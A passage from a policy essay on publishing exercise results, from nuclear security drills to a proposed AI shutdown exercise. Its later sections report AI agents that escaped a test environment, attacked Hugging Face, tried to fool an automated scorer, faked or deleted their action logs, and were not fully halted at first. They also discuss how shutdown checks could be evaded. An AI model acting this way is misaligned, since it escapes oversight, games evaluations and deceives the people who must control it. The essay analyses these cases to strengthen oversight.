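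The stated aim is for operators to find deficiencies at their own plants, and they know their sites best. But an operator that designs the attack on its own plant has a reason to avoid the weakness that worries it most. DeMarzo and colleagues described this problem, in which the party under test chooses the test. In 2025, 91% of exercises were effective. A rise to 95% by 2030 would not show that plants had become safer.

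The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* accuses the agency of cutting security oversight to a level not seen since the day before the 2001 attacks. The group has campaigned on nuclear safety for decades. Its comparison is too strong for the mock attacks, at least while the NRC still runs them, but it has a better case about the period after 2028.

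### One report for officials and another for the public

The NRC publishes these figures because Congress requires it to. The Atomic Energy Act obliges it to report to two congressional committees at least once a year, as NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* (2025) notes. The report must describe the results of each mock attack and any relevant corrective action. The NRC must produce an unclassified version and, according to NRC (2026), a classified one if needed. For 2025, it put the details in a non-public enclosure marked "Official Use Only".

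The NRC sent the 2025 report to Congress on 16 June 2026 and released the public part eight days later, according to its *Letter to the Honorable Shelley Moore Capito* (2026). The public therefore waited six to 18 months, depending on when in the year an exercise took place. That is slow, but the delay gives plants time to fix what the attackers found.

The law also avoids a problem that Matthews and Postlewaite identified, where an organisation that must publish its test results stops testing. The law requires the NRC to run the evaluations as well as report them, though the NRC can still change how hard they are.

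GAO writes both a restricted and a public version of some audit reports. In 2019, it published an unclassified version of a classified report on the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) covert tests of airport security. Since 2015, TSA's testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a process for fixing them, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none. Readers didn't learn what the vulnerabilities were, but they could see that the process wasn't working. Members of Congress could ask about those two numbers at the next hearing, and publishing them would help a terrorist very little.

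Producing a restricted version of a report can reduce what the public sees. The Pentagon's test office reports every year on whether new weapons work. For fiscal year 2021, it produced a controlled edition alongside the public one, and watchdog groups complained that it had withheld information from the public that earlier reports would have included. The office could reply that adversaries also read its reports and would find a list of a fighter jet's faults useful. Both points are reasonable, but outsiders can't weigh them without knowing what kind of information was removed.

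Organisers can reduce this problem by keeping the same measures in the public version every year and explaining any they drop. If the NRC left out the number of ineffective exercises next year, anyone with the previous report would notice. Readers of CISA's public reports on Cyber Storm cannot detect omissions this way, because few figures recur from one report to the next.

### Exercise Pegasus and the three-month deadline

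In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each publish a report within three months of a civil emergency exercise, and an action plan stating who would do what within six months of the exercise. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* allows an exception only for national security. The Inquiry also wanted a single online archive of reports and plans, open to everyone who works on emergencies.

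All four governments replied within the six months they had been given, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The UK government accepted the principle but weakened most of the details:

| | What the Inquiry recommended | What the UK government agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises covered | All civil emergency exercises | "Tier 1" exercises, the largest national ones |
| Report | Published within three months | Published, but this may take up to 12 months |
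| Action plan | Published within six months | Guidance advises agreeing one within six months, with no promise to publish it |
| Reasons for secrecy | National security | "Justifiable reasons", of which national security is an example |
| Archive | One for the whole UK | Officials were still testing options in mid-2025 |

The promise is still an improvement on the secrecy over Cygnus, which was also a Tier 1 exercise. The government plans a Tier 1 exercise every year until 2030, so the public should get about one report a year. But "justifiable reasons" could cover almost anything, including the arguments about candour that officials used over Cygnus.

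Exercise Pegasus was the first big test of the promise. It simulated a pandemic of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Parallel Parliament (2025) lists its main dates as 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. Thousands of people took part across the UK. In Scotland, Shetland took part in more depth than other places to test the effects on a remote community, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026).

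Three months after the last of those days would have been the end of January 2026, but the exercise also had a fourth phase, on recovery, planned for the following summer. In *Disease Control*, the health minister Dalton (2025) said a single report would cover all four phases. In January, a government whip told the House of Lords to expect it "this winter" (Hansard (2026)), and in March the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gave the date as winter 2026. The report had apparently not come out by early December, 13 months after the last main exercise day.

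The Inquiry's deadline runs from the end of the exercise, so an organiser that adds a phase nearly a year later can postpone the deadline for all the earlier phases, whether or not it means to. The recovery phase may well help explain earlier decisions. But officials could have reported on the first three phases separately, since the lessons about containing a virus don't depend on how the country recovers from it. CISA published its last two Cyber Storm reports in about five months.

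Less than five months after the last main day of Pegasus, the UK government (2026) published a strategy disclosing that the exercise had revealed a need for clearer decision-making roles, frameworks and guidance, "particularly for local systems". People in local government had also complained that nobody shared the lessons of Cygnus. The strategy doesn't explain what went wrong in Pegasus, so readers can't tell whether a few councils or most of them were unsure whom to call.

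It does list actions, including one for the Cabinet Office to publish what it expects of the departments that lead on each type of emergency. The UK Government promised in July 2025 to do this by the end of that year, so the work appears to have slipped by at least three months. Outsiders can see the delay only because the government published a date. None of the 39 recommendations from the ninth Cyber Storm has one.

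The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page links to a public dashboard on those recommendations. A similar dashboard for exercise findings would continuously update the public on the kind of information they got from GAO's one-time audit of the first Cyber Storm, though the government would be assessing its own progress. The health department led the Pegasus exercise and would also lead the response to a real pandemic. The government has rejected the Inquiry's proposal for an independent statutory body on preparedness. Instead, it planned expert panels with outside chairs, which would start work in April 2026. It promised to publish the panels' conclusions and its response unless secrecy rules prevented it. Panels that review documents and interview officials could learn a lot, but they won't have observed the exercises themselves.

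### Cyber Europe

The closest European equivalent to Cyber Storm is Cyber Europe, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, organises every two years. The 2024 edition simulated attacks on the energy sector on 19 and 20 June. ENISA (2024) published an after-action report on 10 December, just under six months later. The report runs to more than 30 pages, and ENISA labels it TLP:CLEAR.

In *Cyber Europe tests the EU Cyber Preparedness in the Energy Sector* (2024), ENISA promised before the analysis began that the report would include the weaknesses it identified. Such a promise makes it harder for an organiser to publish only good news, though it can still choose how precisely to describe the weaknesses.

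The attendance figures need the same care as those for GridEx. The June announcement mentions "over 1000 experts", while ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* (2024) gives about 5,000 participants. The figures could both be correct if the first left out some kinds of player, but a reader who compared the number of experts in one edition with the number of participants in another would see growth that might not be real.

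The report probably doesn't contain everything that ENISA or the players learned. National agencies and energy companies presumably keep their own notes, and ENISA would have the same reasons as CISA for not naming a company that failed. ENISA can't fine a power company or make it fix anything. Cyber Europe is therefore good evidence that a multinational cyber exercise can produce a substantial public report within six months, but it doesn't show that participants would accept grades.

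### What a voluntary exercise could copy

| Feature | Who uses it | What would limit it in GridEx or Cyber Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators from outside the organisation | FEMA and the NRC | Hundreds of sites play at once, and companies can refuse visitors |
| Criteria set before the exercise | FEMA and the NRC | Each company adapts the scenario, so the same grade could mean different things |
| Counts of failures without names | The NRC and GAO | The organiser has to ask every participant the same questions |
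| Results for named participants | FEMA | Companies could leave or choose easier scenarios |
| Publication whatever the result | The NRC by law, the UK government by promise | NERC has no such legal duty, but could make the promise |
| A separate restricted version | The NRC, GAO and the Pentagon's test office | The organiser can move embarrassing material into it |
| A deadline for fixing serious failures | FEMA, with the NRC behind it | The organisers can't punish a company that misses it |

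The biggest difference from GridEx is that a nuclear plant can't opt out of its drills, because it needs a licence and the NRC can take that away. Local governments around the plants can refuse to take part. Suffolk County refused to join emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island in the 1980s, and the finished plant never entered commercial service. The plant's owner bore the cost of that refusal. If a utility leaves GridEx because it dislikes the grading, it misses some practice and the organisers have one fewer participant.

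The NRC carried out 18 inspections in 2025 as part of a three-year cycle, which implies around 54 sites. At that rate, inspecting the more than 370 organisations in GridEx VIII would take over 20 years. E-ISAC could instead send observers to a small random sample, perhaps 20 organisations that had agreed when they registered that they might be chosen. This would give a rough idea of how common a problem was, provided that few backed out.

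Counts of failures without names would be the easiest feature to copy, because NERC and CISA already send their participants questionnaires.

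## How an exercise in halting AI systems should report its results

In an AI halt exercise, participants rehearse ordering AI systems to stop, confirming that they have stopped, and running essential services without them. As of early December 2026, no published results from such an exercise are known, though a company or government may have held one in private. The nearest precedents are the reports AI companies publish when their systems actually get out of control.

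### What governments and companies have rehearsed

CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated incident involving an AI system. Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together* reported that the exercise helped CISA identify whom to contact at private companies, and that CISA planned a second one. The main public product was a playbook on sharing information about such incidents, which CISA released in January 2025, but it doesn't show how well the players did in the exercise.

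Research institutes have published more. RAND, an American research organisation, ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026 and published an after-action report on them, *Infinite Potential*. Players acted as policymakers in a scenario where China exploited Americans' distrust of AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. They struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. In one of the games behind RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the government had no reliable way to assess a dangerous model and had to depend on the developer's own, possibly biased, assessments. A government that ordered a halt could likewise have to rely on the developer to confirm that its systems had stopped.

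RAND can publish such findings without embarrassing anyone, because its players only pretend to be a government. The same goes for the AI crisis simulation in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), held alongside a conference in Washington. These games are evidence about who might order an AI system to stop, but they didn't involve halting a real one.

AI companies rehearse for emergencies in private. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages critical infrastructure. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, but it didn't describe any results. According to The Strategist, an Australian policy website, China's national emergency plan has listed AI security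 alongside earthquakes and cyber attacks since February 2025, but that doesn't show that China has rehearsed a response.

### How OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) could hack. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and later added dated updates to the same page, so readers can see what the company knew at each date. It published a technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended, whereas recent Cyber Storm reports took about five months.

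OpenAI included some embarrassing details. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents misusing a program that supplied them with software. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 20 July, a week after its agents had finished, OpenAI found out that they had probably attacked Hugging Face.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the 37-page report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. It also contains no code, unlike the account Hugging Face published in July.

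The passage about the shutdown is the most useful for anyone planning a halt exercise. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything using the main model's family was off. On 29 July, it found another version of the model still getting a little traffic and shut that down too. OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of the main model to 25 July, which suggests that the 23 July reports hadn't covered everything.

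A company searching its own computers under public scrutiny received confirmation of a stop, and that confirmation turned out to be wrong. Readers know this only because OpenAI chose to publish both dates.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms.

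Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for the data they wanted. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's AI.

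OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had done and whether they had tried to hide it. They ruled out questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were any good. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, which ended on 13 July, so the investigators could not check what OpenAI wrote about the shutdown. CrowdStrike, a security company that was advising OpenAI, helped validate key findings, but outsiders can't read its work, which makes it less reassuring to them.

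Even so, the investigators added a lot:

- They counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that the agents had improvised, and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.
- They gave a different account of the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for material that would help them solve their test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.
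- They got better evidence out of OpenAI. It had first given them about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, it supplied a much larger set, which covered nearly all the agents that had used the message board.

If the investigators had published after their first visit, they would have relied on a sample that the company under investigation had picked.

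Their work had a weakness that a halt exercise should avoid. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR acknowledges it can't rule out that the model misled them. The problem would be worse if an evaluator asked an AI system to confirm that its own copies had stopped.

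### Who controlled the wording

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private report had over 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The public report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls while drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it shows the problem with investigators who can only investigate when a company invites them.

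A commenter on a forum copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, either voluntarily or by law. METR has itself proposed deeper investigations that would look for root causes and assess the developer's fixes. These could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings first, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

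NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. This should help evaluators learn more, but it doesn't settle what they may publish.

### What the law makes companies disclose

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents when they happen, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The main rules come from states and the European Union.

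| Rule | What developers of the most capable models must report | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The state's emergency office. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred | A new office in the state's financial regulator, which will publish annual reports |
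| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, which must protect trade secrets |

SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. They can black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify what they removed as far as they can without exposing that information. A report on a halting exercise could easily follow the same rule.

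None of these laws seems to cover a rehearsal in which some systems fail to stop. Under SB 53, for example, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, though a model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count even if no one is hurt. The organiser of a failed halt exercise would therefore probably break no law by publishing nothing. This is an inference from the laws' wording, and no regulator appears to have ruled on it.

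On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to work with experts on possible new AI requirements, and the state named the experts five days later in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They had to consider whether incidents such as the Hugging Face attack should count as critical, and whether developers should have to build a "kill switch", an emergency shutoff that an independent organisation would keep testing. Their advice was due on 16 November. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order doesn't itself require a kill switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

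Finding testers will also take time. California will approve independent organisations to assess AI systems under SB 813, a law from September, but the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for applicants (Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026)).

Two members of the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their models after a catastrophic incident. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches and mandatory incident reporting could win very large majorities in the Congress elected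 in November, though he is less sure of this than of some other measures.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) objects that proposals for halting AI systems concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out that decision. A halt exercise could provide evidence on how to carry it out, if it measured the right things.

### What a halt exercise should measure

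Several writers have suggested parts of such a test. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation checks that agents it has told to stop have stopped acting and can no longer reach its systems. The agents should be working as a team, since the Hugging Face attack showed that agents can do things together that tests of single agents would miss. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* calls for independent records to confirm that a stop has worked, and a demonstration that operators can keep essential functions going without the AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists questions officials would need to answer before ordering a shutdown, including how to verify it.

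The five measures below build on these ideas, but the definitions and warnings in the table aren't taken from those writers.

| Measure | What to record | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to confirmed stop | When the order went out, when each site confirmed, and when somebody independent checked | An average can hide one site that took days |
| Share of known systems stopped | How many systems were on the list, who compiled it, and how many stopped | Systems missing from the list don't count as failures |
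| Accuracy of confirmations | The result of checks at randomly chosen sites that reported a stop | An organiser who picks the sites may pick the best-prepared ones |
| Essential services lost | Which services failed, for how long, and how many people relied on them | Staff may find a simulated loss much easier to handle than a real one |
| Time to restart | How long normal service took to return, and whether the original problem came back | A quick restart may have been a premature one |

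**Time.** The first measure is timed from the order to halt, but a halt can fail before anyone gives that order. OpenAI's staff saw the alarm on 27 June and decided not to stop the test. An exercise should therefore also record how long people take to decide after the first warning. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and that its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI could rehearse the 30-minute rule and publish how often its teams kept to it, which would tell an attacker very little.

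The time taken to halt a system in an exercise can be compared with at least one real case. In July, according to Eurasia Review, Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own tests, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the institute presumably controlled those machines. In a national halt, the people who can turn a system off may work for a cloud company or data centre that had no part in building it.

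**Known systems.** Colgan and colleagues describe how a list of systems could be incomplete. Copies of a model may be running on computers that its developer doesn't control, or an agent may have created accounts that no human knows about. An evaluator could test the list by secretly setting up ten harmless dummy systems before the exercise. If the organisers found only six, they would probably have missed some real systems too.

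The report should also give a count alongside the share of systems stopped. An exercise that stops 39 of 40 copies leaves one running, and that copy could matter a great deal if it can copy itself elsewhere.

A confirmation can be honest and still wrong. A power company might truthfully report that it had cut off a data centre that was now running on its own generators. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They also describe a hypothetical agent that feeds its owner false logs, so the owner would sincerely report that nothing was running.

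Organisers are unlikely to switch off AI that a hospital depends on for an exercise. Staff would probably stop a test copy and simulate the other effects. The report should state which service losses were real and which were simulated, because journalists confused the two after Eligible Receiver.

OpenAI's first attempt to fix its problem shows why a report shouldn't judge a restart only by how quickly work resumes. OpenAI took the compromised program offline on 5 July, had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, the agents were back on the internet.

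### When 90% means 75%

Suppose a government orders 40 sites to stop a particular AI system, and staff at 36 of them confirm that they have done so. (The exercise is invented.) An evaluator chooses 12 of those 36 sites at random, checks them, and finds the system still running at two. If the same proportion of the other confirmations are wrong, the system has stopped at about:

36 × (10 ÷ 12) = 30 sites

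That is 75% of the 40 sites. But the organiser could still write that "90% of sites confirmed that they had stopped the system". This is true, but it would also have been true if the evaluator had found the system running at all 12. Most readers would take it to mean that the system had stopped at 90% of the sites. By the likelihood argument about reassuring statements, the statement is weak evidence that the halt worked.

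The 75% is a rough estimate because the evaluator checked only 12 sites. The usual 95% range runs from 21 to 34 sites, or about 53% to 85%. The estimate also assumes that the system was still running at the four sites that never replied. If all four had stopped it but failed to send the message, the estimate would rise to 34 sites, or 85%, so the evaluator should visit those four as well.

Checks at a sample of 12 of the 36 sites could all find the system halted while it was still running elsewhere. If it were still running at six sites, there would be about a 7% chance that all 12 checks missed it. Checking all 36 would remove this doubt but take three times the effort.

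### Three ways to publish the results

The organiser could publish the whole after-action report, or publish a summary and withhold the rest, as CISA does with Cyber Storm. A third option is tiered reporting, in which an independent evaluator writes both a full report for officials and participants and a public version. The table compares the three options, but the comparison is a matter of judgement because nobody has tried any of them on a halt exercise.

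| Concern | Full publication | Organiser's summary | Tiered reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for attackers | High: it could show which sites are hard to stop and why | Low | Low, if the public version sticks to counts |
| Commercial secrets | Companies would have to reveal where and how they run their models | Safe, but secrecy can also cover embarrassment | Mostly safe, though the evaluator sees them |
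| Candour | Staff have reason to hide failures | Staff can speak freely, but the organiser can tone down what they say | Depends on whether staff trust the evaluator |
| International trust | Strong evidence for other governments, if the organiser is willing to publish failures | Weak, because the organiser is grading itself | Fairly strong, if other governments accept the evaluator |
| What AI systems could learn | How people check a stop, and which checks fail | Very little | Very little from the public version |

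The last row has no equivalent in other exercises, but there is already some evidence on it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had read a published paper about the test they were taking. According to METR, they concluded from the paper that the scorer would read the records of their actions to check for cheating. They then worked hard to fake or delete those records, and managed small-scale fakes in roughly 7% of the records METR examined.

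In that case the agents were wrong, because OpenAI apparently hadn't set up the check they were worried about. But if AI systems read a detailed account of how an evaluator confirms a shutdown, they might similarly try to defeat it. Later systems could also learn the method in training, since developers train them on public text. This is a reason to withhold the evaluator's method, but not the number of checks that failed. A single incident justifies caution but doesn't prove there is a danger.

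A restricted report would need more protection than usual, because the AI systems it describes might be able to read it. In July, the agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. If OpenAI had kept a full halt report there, restricting it to a few employees might not have stopped the systems it described from reading it. The evaluator should store the report where those systems can't reach it, and shouldn't ask them to help analyse it.

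Removing companies' names would achieve less than it does in GridEx, because only a few companies build the most capable models. GAO had this problem when it secretly tested whether four chatbots would help plan attacks. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) describes how GAO's November 2026 report labels the products A to D and never discloses which produced which plan. But the report names the products tested, and all four produced a viable plan, so readers know that each one failed. GAO did withhold its prompts and some details of the plans. The test is a good precedent for letting an outsider write the public version, although GAO could test ordinary consumer products without the companies' help, and a halt exercise would need their cooperation.

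International trust could matter more for a halt exercise than for Cyber Storm. If governments ever agreed to pause some kind of AI development, each would want evidence that the others could stop their systems. A summary written by a rival would hardly be enough. Full publication would be more convincing, but few governments would show a rival which of their data centres had failed to halt when ordered. An evaluator that both sides accepted might solve this, but it is far from certain that both would let it in.

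### The case for an independent author

Tiered reporting looks like the best of the three, mainly because the organiser doesn't get to choose between reporting "90% confirmed" and "75% stopped". The organiser's summary would be cheaper and easier to arrange, and it would be good enough if the organiser promised beforehand to publish all five measures whatever the results, as American nuclear regulators must publish their counts of failed mock attacks. Without such a promise, an organiser could always make a bad result sound better by choosing which true statement to publish.

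But an independent author is only as useful as the terms it works under. METR had no power to insist on anything, and OpenAI chose the dates and could remove what it liked. For a halt exercise, the evaluator should:

- publish the list of measures before the exercise starts
- choose which sites to check, without telling the organiser in advance
- let participants ask for removals only to protect security, trade secrets or personal details
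- note every removal in the public version, and whether it affects the conclusions
- publish the main figures by a fixed date, even if the full analysis takes longer
- give the full report to an auditor such as GAO, which can later check whether the public version was fair

It would also help if the evaluator didn't depend on AI developers for its next job. California's proposal for ongoing independent tests of kill switches could provide that independence if the state, rather than the developer, chose the evaluator. A developer that pays its own evaluator and can replace it the next year would have much the same influence that METR worried about.

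In the invented exercise, the public version might then read:

> Staff at 36 of 40 sites confirmed that they had stopped the system. We checked 12 of these 36, chosen at random, and found it still running at two. We estimate that it stopped at 30 of the 40 sites, and the true number is probably between 21 and 34. At the participants' request, we have left out the sites' locations and our method of checking, neither of which affects the estimate.

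An attacker would learn from this figure that some sites fail to stop when told to, but not which ones. A legislator would learn that the government can't yet rely on a site's claim that it has stopped, and could ask for the same figure after the next exercise.
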